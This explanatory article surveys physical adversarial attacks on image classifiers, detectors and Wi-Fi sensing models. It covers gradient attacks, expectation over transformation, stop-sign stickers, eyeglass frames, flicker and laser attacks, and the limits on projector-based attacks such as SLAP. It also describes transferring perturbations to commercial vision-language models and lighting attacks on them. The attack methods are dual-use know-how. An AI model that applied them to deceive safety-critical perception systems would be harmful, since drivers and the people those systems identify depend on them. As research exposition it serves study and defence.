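# Physical adversarial attacks on vision and wireless systems: the SLAP projector attack and the constraints compared

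## Adversarial examples, cameras and radio receivers

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer, usually by a change too small for a person to notice or care about. Most of the research concerns digital images, where the attacker edits the numbers in the file. Real attackers often can't reach those numbers, because a car's camera produces them inside the car and a Wi-Fi receiver produces its own inside a chip. They have to change something in the physical world that the sensor will pick up. SLAP (Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations), an attack from 2021, uses a projector to cast a computed pattern of light onto an object such as a stop sign. The radio counterpart is a transmitter that adds a weak signal to someone else's. Some wireless researchers argue that attackers of vision systems have the easier job. Judging that claim requires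 knowing how the attacks work in theory and how each sensor processes what it receives before passing it to a model.

### The problem the attacker solves

An image classifier takes in an image as a long list of numbers (150,528 of them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) and returns one probability per label, such as 0.93 for "stop sign", 0.04 for "speed limit" and the remaining 0.03 spread over the other labels. An object detector must also find the objects. It proposes many boxes, gives each a position, a confidence and a set of label scores, then discards those that score below a threshold or overlap a higher-scoring one. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from a detector therefore has to push every box that covers the sign below the threshold, rather than change a single list of probabilities as with a classifier.

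A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is, given the right answer y. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the right label. It is 0.07 when that probability is 0.93, and 3.0 when it is 0.05. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Developers train a model by computing the slope for each of its parameters and nudging the parameters so that the loss falls. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and uses the same software to compute a slope for each number in the *input*, which measures how much the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker then nudges the pixels so that the loss rises.

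With no limit on the nudging this would be a silly exercise, since anyone can change a model's answer by replacing the picture. The standard digital problem therefore has a budget:

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, f the model, L the loss and d the perturbation. The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of d. Researchers most often use the max norm, the largest change to any single number, so ε = 8/255 means that no pixel value changes by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label instead minimises the loss for that label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the problem for any set of allowed perturbations. They wrote that, for images, the set should capture which pictures look alike to a person. The max norm only roughly approximates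 this, and they left better notions of similarity to future work.

### Why tiny changes add up

A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1. A linear classifier for stop signs multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "stop sign". Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05 and the total for one image is +2, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.88.

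The attacker now lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change shifts the total by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but all 10,000 shifts lower it, by 5 altogether. The total falls from +2 to −3 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.05, although no pixel changes by more than about two and a half brightness steps. A change of only 0.004 per pixel, or about one brightness step, is enough to bring the total to zero. This is 2 divided by the sum of the absolute weights (500). Doubling that change turns +2 into exactly −2, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives this formula for linear classifiers in general.

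Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, most of the shifts cancel, and the total typically moves by 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. On an image of only 100 pixels, the attack itself would move the total by just 0.05. The attack's large effect therefore depends on both the number of inputs and the attacker's ability to choose the sign of each shift so that the effects add up.

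Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first demonstrated adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a label of their choice, and found one that was hard to see for every network and image they studied. On handwritten digits, alterations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced the attacked network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

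Szegedy and colleagues thought these inputs lay in rare "pockets" that random sampling would seldom hit. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks behave linearly enough for the sum above to apply to them too. If so, a single step should suffice. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each slope, and adds ε times that sign to each pixel. On a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, this method is exactly optimal, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 (a large change, though a person can still read the digits). With ε = 0.007, it changed a deep network's label for a photograph of a panda. These results are decent evidence for the linear account, but it can't be a complete explanation. Mądry and colleagues later found adversarial perturbations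 that point partly *against* the gradient at the original image, and in a linear model such a perturbation would lower the loss.

### Projected gradient descent

If the slopes change along the way, it pays to take many small steps and look again after each one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does that:

1. Start at the original input plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every number by a small fixed step in the direction of its slope's sign.
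3. Project back: wherever a number has strayed more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often a hundred times or more. Then, if time allows, start again from other random points and keep the best result.

(The "descent" in the name is a convention. The attacker descends on the negative of the loss, which amounts to climbing.)

This climb may not end at the highest point, because the loss surface of a deep network has many separate peaks. To test how much that matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at different perturbations but at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better. This remains a conjecture, but PGD is still a standard benchmark nearly a decade later. Physical attacks can run the same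 loop by inserting a description of the projector, the camera or the radio path between d and f.

### What the attacker knows

Step 2 uses the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. An attack is white-box if the attacker has these parameters and black-box otherwise. Under the definitions of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and a "gray-box" attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters.

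A black-box attacker has two main options. The first is to send the target model many inputs and learn from its outputs. The second, called transfer, is to compute the perturbation on a model the attacker owns and then use it on the target. In the first experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for one digit classifier produced error rates between 2% and 87% on another, depending on the pair. Transferred examples are usually weaker than white-box ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs to resist attack, it kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and 64% against transferred examples.

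Besides not knowing the model, an attacker may have to choose a perturbation before the image exists. This requires a universal perturbation, a single d that works on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built them by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current d failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest extra change that would do it, then projected the result back into the budget. With 10,000 images and a budget of 10 brightness steps, one perturbation changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 unseen photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Some of these perturbations also transferred to other networks. The one computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five.

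Later models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD on freely available image models and transferred the results to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. They altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events by at most 8/255 and asked six systems whether the pictures were genuine. The share of answers that called the event fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for a Gemini 3 model.

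Training a classifier on attacked images partially protects it but lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tested 30 classifiers of everyday photographs hardened in this way and found a mean accuracy of 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack at 4/255. The same architectures without hardening averaged 8.5 points higher on clean images. One of the four hardened classifiers tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) did better, with accuracy falling from 79.7% to 62.3% under attack.

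### What a camera records

The numbers so far apply only if the attacker can write d directly into the input, which an attacker working through a camera cannot do. The camera's lens focuses light onto a grid of sensor elements, usually behind red, green and blue filters, and each element collects light throughout the exposure. Once an element is full, or saturated, its pixel reads 255 and more light has no effect on it. Many cameras set the exposure automatically from the brightness of the scene, so a strong light in one corner can darken the rest of the image.

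Next, an image processor balances the colours and applies a tone curve, which stretches the dark end of the scale and squeezes the bright end. With a typical curve (output equals input to the power 1/2.2), going from 10% to 20% of full light raises a pixel's value by 33 on a scale of 0 to 255, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by only 13. An attacker who adds the same amount of light therefore changes the pixels much more on a dark surface than on a bright one. Finally, the processor rounds each value to one of 256 levels, which removes any finer differences.

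*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which change the pixels after the camera has formed the image, from physical attacks, which have to pass through the camera first.

### What a radio receiver records

Light and radio are both waves, but light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second, and a camera sensor records only its average intensity. A 5 GHz Wi-Fi signal oscillates five billion times a second, slowly enough for a receiver to track the wave itself. The receiver compares the incoming wave with one from its own oscillator and stores two numbers per sample, I (in phase) and Q (a quarter-cycle off). Engineers treat the pair as one complex number, whose length is the wave's amplitude and whose angle is its phase. Two radio waves of the same frequency and strength can combine to twice the amplitude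 or cancel out, depending on their phases when they meet, whereas adding a second lamp always makes a wall brighter.

Transmitters encode data in a signal's phase and amplitude. The simplest scheme, BPSK, uses two opposite phases to carry one bit per symbol. QPSK uses four phases, and 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of phase and amplitude. Modern Wi-Fi also divides its band into many narrow subcarriers and sends symbols on all of them in parallel. A 20 MHz channel has 64 subcarriers under an older standard, and a 160 MHz channel has up to 2,048 under Wi-Fi 6 (Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues, 2026, *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection*).

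Distance, walls and bodies alter the amplitude and phase of each subcarrier, and the receiver must undo these changes to decode the data. Each packet therefore opens with a preamble containing predefined training symbols. Suppose the training symbol on one subcarrier is 1 and arrives with half the amplitude and its phase shifted by a quarter-turn. The receiver then estimates the channel's effect as multiplication by 0.5i, and divides later symbols on that subcarrier by 0.5i to recover them. Together, these estimates, one complex number for each subcarrier and each pair of transmitting and receiving antennas, are the channel state information (CSI).

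Receivers compute CSI only to read the data, but it also works as a crude picture of the room. A person who walks, sits down or waves changes the reflections and therefore the CSI. Cotti and colleagues trained a model to distinguish twelve conditions in one room, including walking, clapping, lying down and nobody present. Its median accuracy was 96.6% with four receiving antennas. Other models use CSI for localisation, which means working out where a person or device is. Many, including *FuseFi* (2025), use only the amplitude, because noise and imperfect synchronisation between the two radios affect the phase more.

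A second family of models works on the raw I and Q samples instead of CSI. *Deep Learning at the Physical Layer* (Restuccia and Melodia, 2020) describes two tasks for these models. Modulation recognition identifies the modulation scheme a transmitter is using, for instance so that a receiver can switch its decoder to match. Radio fingerprinting identifies the individual device from tiny flaws in its circuitry.

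Like image classifiers, these models are vulnerable to many small input changes that add up. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small perturbation that makes a modulation classifier label a QPSK signal as 16-QAM. The activity model of Cotti and colleagues takes three seconds of CSI as input, or 460,800 amplitudes over the four antennas, about three times as many numbers as a 224-by-224 colour image. Small changes across so many values could have a large combined effect, if an attacker with a transmitter can get them to line up at someone else's antenna.

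## From changing pixels to changing objects

A physical attacker changes an object, its lighting, the sensor or the radio medium, while a digital attacker edits the numbers the sensor has already produced. Using malware to rewrite video frames inside a car's computer is a digital attack, and putting a transparent sticker on the camera's lens is a physical one.

### Two sets of reachable images

Take a photograph x of a stop sign. The digital attacker can reach every image within a small budget of it:

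D = { x + d : ‖d‖ ≤ ε }

For the physical attacker, let s be the scene and a an act that changes it, such as putting a sticker on the sign. Let u stand for everything the attacker doesn't control, including the camera's distance and angle, the ambient light and the sensor's noise. If C is the process that turns a scene into an image, the attacker can reach

P = { C(a(s), u) : a is feasible and u can occur }

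Neither set contains the other. A black sticker on a white letter may take a pixel from 230 to 30, a change of 200 brightness steps, which no budget of 8 or 16 allows. In the other direction, D includes an image in which every second pixel is 8 steps brighter and the rest are 8 steps darker, across both the sign and the sky behind it. Nobody can paint the sky, and a pattern on the sign would have to line up with the pixel grid of a moving camera. (With ε at 255, D would contain every possible image, so this argument holds only for the small budgets that digital attackers normally accept.)

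The digital attacker picks the image itself, while the physical attacker picks only the act a, and the camera then returns a different image for each u. A sticker that works from one spot on the road may therefore fail ten metres further on.

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) measured the difference between altering pixels and altering physical objects. A digital attack that could alter a whole face fooled a face recognition network every time and changed the face's pixels by only 1.7 brightness steps on average. Just printing a perturbation and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than thirteen times the size of the attack.

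### Printed photographs and the problem of distance

Even so, some digital perturbations still work after being printed and photographed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed clean and altered photographs on an office printer, photographed them with a phone, cropped the results automatically and fed them to Inception v3, a network that labels everyday objects. They changed no pixel by more than 16 steps and made no allowance for the printer or the camera, yet the network mislabelled a large fraction of the altered pictures.

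They also introduced the destruction rate, the share of successful digital examples that the model classifies correctly again after they are printed and photographed. If 80 altered images fool the model as files but it labels 20 of those correctly from the photographs, the destruction rate is 25%.

The conditions were easy for the attacker. The phone pointed roughly straight at the page in ordinary indoor light, and the printout reproduced the whole picture, so the attacker controlled the background as well as the object. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) used the same measure at different distances and found that changing the distance severely disrupted most attacks. One would expect this of fine patterns, because at twice the distance an object covers a quarter as many pixels. Each pixel then averages an area that four pixels covered before, and alternating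 light and dark dots blend into grey.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by building the distortions into the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for an input that works on average over many random views:

maximise E[log P(y′ | t(x′))] − λ · E[dist(t(x′), t(x))] over x′

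x′ is what the attacker makes, either a flat picture or the surface colouring of a solid object, and x is the unaltered version. The transformation t is drawn at random from a distribution T of rotations, distances, lighting changes and so on, and t(x′) is the image that reaches the classifier. E is the average over those draws. The first term grows with the probability of y′, the wrong label the attacker wants. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises visible change, measured in the final image rather than on the object.

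Suppose there are only two equally likely views, near and far. Pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from nearby and 0.01 from far away, while pattern B gives it 0.6 from both distances. The average log probability is −2.3 for A and −0.5 for B, so B scores higher, even though A is much stronger from nearby.

Averaging over every possible view is impossible, so each step of gradient ascent samples new transformations, computes a gradient through each and moves x′ along the average gradient. This works only if software can calculate how a small change on the object alters the final image. That calculation is fairly easy for a solid object in a fixed pose, because a simple renderer computes each pixel as a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant.

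Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 1,000 photographs, with a random wrong label for each and 1,000 random distortions per photograph. The classifier returned the chosen label in 96.4% of cases on average. For 200 simulated combinations of a solid object and a wrong label, the average was 83.4%. They then had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in colour and photographed each 100 times from different sides. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it some other wrong label in 16 and recognised it in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, made another error in 31 and was right in 10.

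Two objects are enough to prove that such things can exist, but too few to estimate how often the method works. The attackers could also colour the whole surface. The turtle only partly answers the objection about distance, because the camera distances in T varied by just a fifth, from 2.5 to 3 units. EOT offers no guarantee for views outside T, and widening T requires larger visible changes. The average visible change was about a hundred times larger for the simulated solid objects than for the flat photographs.

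### Colours that a printer can print

Before EOT, Sharif and colleagues had tackled a narrower version of the problem. They wanted eyeglass frames that would make a face recognition system fail to recognise the wearer (dodging) or mistake the wearer for a specific other person (impersonation). The attack could change only the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image. To make one pattern work on many pictures, they minimised the summed loss over a set of photographs of the wearer, and shifted and rotated the frames slightly at each step. They also added two penalties.

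The first is total variation, or TV, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(d) = Σ √( (d[i,j] − d[i+1,j])² + (d[i,j] − d[i,j+1])² )

A single pixel that is 0.5 brighter than its surroundings adds about 1.7 to this sum. A 10 by 10 block of such pixels adds 19.7, or about 0.2 per pixel, because only the differences at its edges count. The penalty therefore favours patches of even colour, which a camera can record and which look more like ordinary eyewear. Many later attacks use the same penalty, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) lists seven of them.

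The second penalty is the non-printability score, or NPS. For a pixel of colour p̂ and a set of printable colours, it multiplies together the distances from p̂ to every printable colour:

NPS(p̂) = Π |p̂ − p|

The product is zero if p̂ is printable, because one of the distances is then zero. For a printer with just two shades of grey, 0.1 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.8 scores 0, a pixel of 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and a pixel of 1.0 scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Sharif and colleagues found the printable colours by printing a palette and photographing it, then reduced these to 30 representative colours to save computing time.

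Three of the four authors wore the printed frames. In the dodging tests, each of them fooled both networks in at least 80% of the photographs, though one needed larger frames for one of the networks. Impersonation results varied much more. Of six attempts with random targets, four succeeded in 88% to 100% of the photographs and two in only 16%. Those two failed completely when the system also required a minimum confidence before naming anyone. The experiment took place in a room without outside windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance and keeping a neutral expression, so it resembles an access gate more than a street camera.

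A mathematical penalty can only approximate what looks normal to a bystander. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later trained a second network on real eyeglass designs to generate the frames, and reported better robustness and less conspicuous results (*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, 2019).

### Stickers on road signs

A road sign is a harder target than a face at a gate, because the camera approaches it from far away. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, combined the earlier tools in one objective:

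minimise λ‖M·d‖ + NPS + E[ L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d)), y′) ] over d

M is a mask, with ones where a sticker may go and zeros elsewhere, so the background stays unchanged. Each xᵢ is an image of the sign, and Tᵢ moves and tilts the stickers to match the sign in that image. L is the loss for the wrong label y′. The average serves the same purpose as in EOT, but Eykholt and colleagues used photographs of real signs at various distances and angles as well as synthetic distortions. They argued that synthetic distortions alone may miss physical effects.

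The position of the stickers also mattered, so the researchers first found the areas where the classifier was most sensitive by computing a perturbation over the whole sign with a penalty that favours a few large changes. They then placed the mask over those areas and made it look like graffiti or abstract art, which drivers tend to ignore.

In the lab, they photographed a stop sign with black and white stickers from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A classifier of 17 American signs labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs. They then drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a phone, and the classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Graffiti-shaped stickers succeeded in only 10 of 15 lab photographs. On a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, a new set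 of abstract stickers succeeded in 12 of 15 photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

The drive is better evidence than the lab result, because the lab test used only 15 photographs and several of its successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 15 degrees, for example, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.39 and "Stop" 0.30. The researchers also made the attack easier than it would be in practice by cropping each picture to the sign by hand before classification. With partly random cropping, the success rate on the first classifier fell to 70%.

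A car has no one to crop the image, so it first uses a detector to find the sign. Whether physical attacks could fool detectors was briefly disputed. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that existing attacks failed against them, and Eykholt and colleagues responded with an extended version of their attack that fooled YOLO, a widely used detector. Tests on commercial vehicles address the separate question of whether fooling a detector also fools the car.

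### The problem space

NPS, TV and the mask each describe a limit on what the attacker can do or get away with. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put such limits into one framework. They call the numbers that a model receives the feature space, and the real objects behind them (programs, documents, faces) the problem space. An attack in the problem space has to respect four constraints:

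- **Available transformations:** the changes that the attacker can make at all.
- **Preserved semantics:** what must stay the same about the object. Malware must still do its damage, for instance.
- **Plausibility:** whether the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the attack survives filtering, compression and other steps that come before the model.

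The table applies these to three attacks. The first two columns follow Pierazzi and colleagues' comparison, and the third applies the same scheme to the stop sign.

| Constraint | Edit to an image file | Eyeglass frames | Stop-sign stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Any pixel, in whole steps from 0 to 255 | Printable colours that still work when the head turns | Printed stickers on the sign only |
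| Preserved semantics | A small budget keeps the subject the same | People still recognise the wearer | Drivers should still read "Stop" |
| Plausibility | The change is too small to see | Smooth colours, as on real frames | Resembles graffiti or art |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Not considered | Discussed, but weak under some lighting and distances | 70% success with partly random cropping |

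Pierazzi and colleagues also proved a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for such attacks. A problem-space attack is possible only if some permitted change to the numbers would fool the model. This isn't enough on its own, because the attacker may have no way to bring that change about. If the attacker can also produce *every* permitted change to the numbers by some valid act, success is certain. They give images as an example, since the attacker can set each pixel independently. This holds for image files but not for physical objects in front of a camera.

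When an attacker can't make exactly the desired change, the nearest feasible one brings other changes with it, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. In their main example, an attacker who wants to add one harmless-looking feature to an Android app must insert code, and that code needs parameters and supporting parts that alter other features too. Pierazzi and colleagues count the side effects of the eyeglass frames as zero. This may be right on a strict reading, because the term covers only changes that the constraints force on the attacker, and a printer's errors are accidents. But those errors still change the input in ways the attacker didn't choose, and at 22.9 per pixel they are hardly negligible.

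The framework comes from software, and it also fits cameras imperfectly because it treats the step from object to numbers as a fixed function. The same program always yields the same features, but a camera returns different numbers each time. The formal definition of robustness to preprocessing also requires the processing to leave the altered object unchanged, which no camera can satisfy. For physical attacks, it is more useful to require that the model still errs in most of the resulting images, and EOT optimises for this.

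### Surface, illumination and sensor

Wei and colleagues classify physical attacks by form, as patches, optical attacks or 3D-printed objects. Sorting them by what the attacker changes shows more about their limits.

Stickers, eyeglass frames and the printed turtle all change a surface, as do the adversarial hats, make-up and face masks that followed. *Face De-Identification* (2026) notes that the adversarial masks came after the pandemic had made face masks ordinary. A surface pattern needs no power and works without the attacker present, but it stays the same for every passer-by and in every light.

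Other attacks, including SLAP, leave the surface alone and change the light on it. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that use projectors, laser beams pointed at the object, shadows and reflected light. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers projected patterns onto the faces of 50 people and fooled two open-source face recognition systems and a commercial one. An attacker can switch off a projector or laser instantly, but its light has to be bright enough to show up against ambient light.

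The last group of attacks interferes with the sensor's reading. Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker must disturb the image enough to fool the model without visibly spoiling the camera's picture. Some of these attacks also use lamps or printed patches, so they are useful tests of the definition.

### Flicker that only a camera records

Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, which starts exposing each row of the picture slightly later than the row before. If a lamp flickers too fast for people to see, it may still be bright during one row's exposure and dim during another's, which leaves stripes in the picture.

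Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, turned this effect into an attack. In slightly simplified form, their model of the picture is

image = I_ambient + I_lamp · g(y)

I_ambient is the scene in ambient light alone, I_lamp is the scene lit only by the attacker's lamp at full power, and g(y) is the lamp's average output, between 0 and 1, while the camera exposes row y. Because g depends only on the row, the attacker can set at most three numbers per row, one for each colour. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is at most 672 numbers, compared with 150,528 colour values in the whole image. But the attacker doesn't have to keep the changes within a budget ε, because people can't see the stripes however strong they are.

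Sayles and colleagues used EOT to handle changes in viewpoint and the unknown moment when the camera starts its exposure. With an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, a classifier labelled a coffee mug as perfume in 84% of 167 photographs taken at various angles. The rate fell to 72% at 1/750 of a second, and the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second, because longer exposures blur the differences between rows. The test phone started a new row about every 10 microseconds, so at 1/2000 of a second each of the 3,024 rows collects light for the time it takes 50 rows to start. At 1/250 of a second, that rises to 400 rows, and neighbouring rows receive almost the same light.

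Bright ambient light also weakened the attack, and the attacker couldn't choose just any wrong label. In simulation, the attack got the mug labeled as perfume in 99% of trials, but got a rifle labeled as binoculars in only 35%. The researchers expected the attack to be usable in dim places or under controlled indoor lighting.

The lamp lights the mug evenly at every instant, so the stripes appear only in the picture. Defining physical attacks as changes to an object's appearance would exclude this case. The set P includes it because the flicker acts on the scene and the camera returns the striped picture. The attack is also a counterexample to the common assumption that a camera can record a physical perturbation only if people can see it.

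### A patch that needs a laser

A printed patch affects every car that passes, which increases the risk that someone will notice. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch that remains harmless until a laser shines into the camera of one chosen vehicle. The laser creates a coloured stripe across the picture, again through the rolling shutter. The model errs only when the patch and the stripe appear together, so the researchers optimised the patch and the laser's settings jointly.

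An earlier attack of this kind, TPatch, used sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser and succeeded in 59% of attempts at 7 metres. L-HAWK averaged 91.9% at 50 metres. Much of its success depended on how well the researchers modelled the camera. Laser light scatters inside a lens and leaves irregular noise, which previous work had treated as normally distributed. Liu and colleagues instead averaged frames from before and during the laser signal and used the difference as their noise model. This model and a method for extending it to other laser angles raised average success from 41.8% to 94.4%. The attacker needs a camera of the same model as the victim's to take these measurements.

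L-HAWK belongs to two groups, because the patch changes a surface and the laser changes the sensor's reading. This complicates the sorting, but the attack still fits the definition, since a single act a may have several parts. L-HAWK also shows why the definition includes the uncontrolled conditions u, because the same patch on the same road produces a normal result for one car and an error for the next.

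### Lighting attacks on vision-language models

Many studies of physical attacks never print anything or shine light on an object. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), for example, tested stickers only as edits to image files, and noted that printing errors and sampling noise would probably weaken real ones. By the definition used here, these are digital perturbations that imitate physical ones. Such edits are a conservative way to test a defence, as this study did, because real stickers should do less damage. That reasoning doesn't justify digital-only tests in a study meant to prove that an attack is practical.

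In their 2026 experiments, Zhao and colleagues ran both kinds of test on vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. They added a half-transparent coloured triangle to each picture and described it with nine numbers: two for position, one for size, three for colour and three for the angles that fix its corners. They searched for the most damaging triangle with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and mixes and mutates them. The algorithm needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients.

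The researchers ran the simulated tests on 300 photographs and four versions of CLIP, a model that compares a picture with short texts and picks the best-matching label. Accuracy fell from 93–98% to 11–36%. An earlier shadow attack, which they ran for comparison, lowered accuracy by only 3 to 16 percentage points. They also transferred triangles to models that answer questions about pictures. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, the share of answers that GPT-4 judged correct fell from 68% to 24%.

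For the physical tests, the researchers shone a flashlight through coloured plastic and a paper cut-out and filmed the result for five to seven seconds at a time. Some models mislabelled objects, and others answered questions wrongly, in one case mistaking a backpack for a vase. The evidence is a set of example videos with per-frame success rates, rather than a large set of trials. The researchers computed the triangles from clean frames of the same scenes and kept the phone on a tripod, so the videos don't show whether the attack works with a moving camera.

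The models also ranked differently in the videos than in the simulation. OpenAI's version of CLIP had the lowest accuracy in the simulation, at 11%, but was among the models fooled less often by the light in the videos. This may be chance, since there were so few videos. Another possible cause is the way the simulation adds light. If it blends colours the usual way, by averaging the triangle's colour with the pixel beneath, a dark triangle of brightness 40 would turn a white wall of brightness 240 into a grey one of 140. A flashlight can't darken a wall, so the search could then have chosen images outside P.

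## How projected light changes what a camera sees

A flashlight can't darken a wall because its light only adds to the light already there, and the wall reflects a share of both. The same is true of a projector. To a first approximation, the value of a pixel in one colour channel is

pixel = 255 · min(1, k · R · (A + P))^(1/2.2)

A is the ambient light falling on the surface, and P is the projected light. R is the reflectance, the share of light of that colour that the surface reflects. The factor k represents the camera's exposure, the minimum represents saturation (clipping), and the exponent represents the typical tone curve. The attacker controls only P, which can range from zero to the projector's maximum. The formula ignores glare, angles and light that bounces between objects, but it is enough to derive three limits on the attacker.

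### Light adds but doesn't subtract

A projector can only add light, so at a fixed exposure no pixel can fall below its value with the projector off. The projector therefore can't darken a white letter from 230 to 30, as a black sticker can.

Many researchers get around this by first projecting plain grey onto the object and treating the result as the unaltered picture. The pattern can then dim some spots and brighten others. There is little room for dimming, though, because projectors apply a curve to the input. With a typical exponent of 2.2, a mid-grey input of 128 produces only 22% of full light. Most of the studies below also measure perturbation size as the difference from the grey-lit picture. Their figures therefore understate how visible the attacks are, because a bystander would also see the grey light appear on the object.

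### The surface restricts the colours

Red paint reflects red light well and absorbs most green and blue. Suppose it reflects 60% of red light and 5% of green and blue. Ambient light supplies 120 units of each colour, and the projector can add up to 800 more of each. An attacker who wants the paint to look turquoise projects full green and blue and no red. The paint then returns 72 units of red (60% of 120) and 46 units each of green and blue (5% of 920), so it still looks reddish. White paint that reflects 80% of every colour would return 96 units of red and 736 each of green and blue, which is a vivid turquoise.

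In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) found the same difference on a real stop sign, where the white letters could take on blue tones but the red background showed mostly shades of red.

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested how surface colour affects a projected attack. They projected adversarial patches onto six ceramic cups that differed only in colour and measured how much a detector's confidence in "cup" fell, averaged over three runs per cup. It fell by 100% on the white, light grey and yellow cups, 78% on the green cup, 46% on the orange cup and 45% on the blue cup.

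### Ambient light shrinks the attacker's share

Lux measures the light falling on a surface, in lumens per square metre. The office projector that Lovisotto and colleagues used put roughly 800 lux of white light on a stop sign from two metres away. If the ambient light on the sign is A lux, the brightest point the attacker can create receives A + 800 lux, while a point the projector leaves dark receives A. If both points have the same colour, reflectance and exposure cancel out, and the ratio of their brightness is (A + 800) / A.

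| Ambient light | Brightest point relative to an unlit one | A pixel of 100 can rise to | Projected light needed for a ratio of 7.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux (slightly dimmed indoor lighting) | 7.7 | 252 | 800 lux |
| 600 lux (a little above office lighting) | 2.3 | 147 | 4,000 lux |
| 18,000 lux (sunny day) | 1.04 | 102 | 120,000 lux |

The third column applies the pixel formula at a fixed exposure. In sunshine, the attacker can raise a pixel value of 100 by only two brightness steps and can't lower it at all. Digital attackers usually allow themselves 8 or 16 steps. To regain the contrast available at 120 lux, the attacker would need 150 times as much light. Evenings are much more favourable to the attacker. Lovisotto and colleagues give about 400 lux for a clear day at sunset and 40 lux for an overcast one, which correspond to ratios of 3 and 21.

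Automatic exposure complicates these figures. The webcam that Lovisotto and colleagues used to measure projected colours shortened its exposure from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. Although the ambient light was five times brighter, the sensor collected only about a third more of it. The projector's brightness had not changed, so the sensor collected almost three quarters less of its light.

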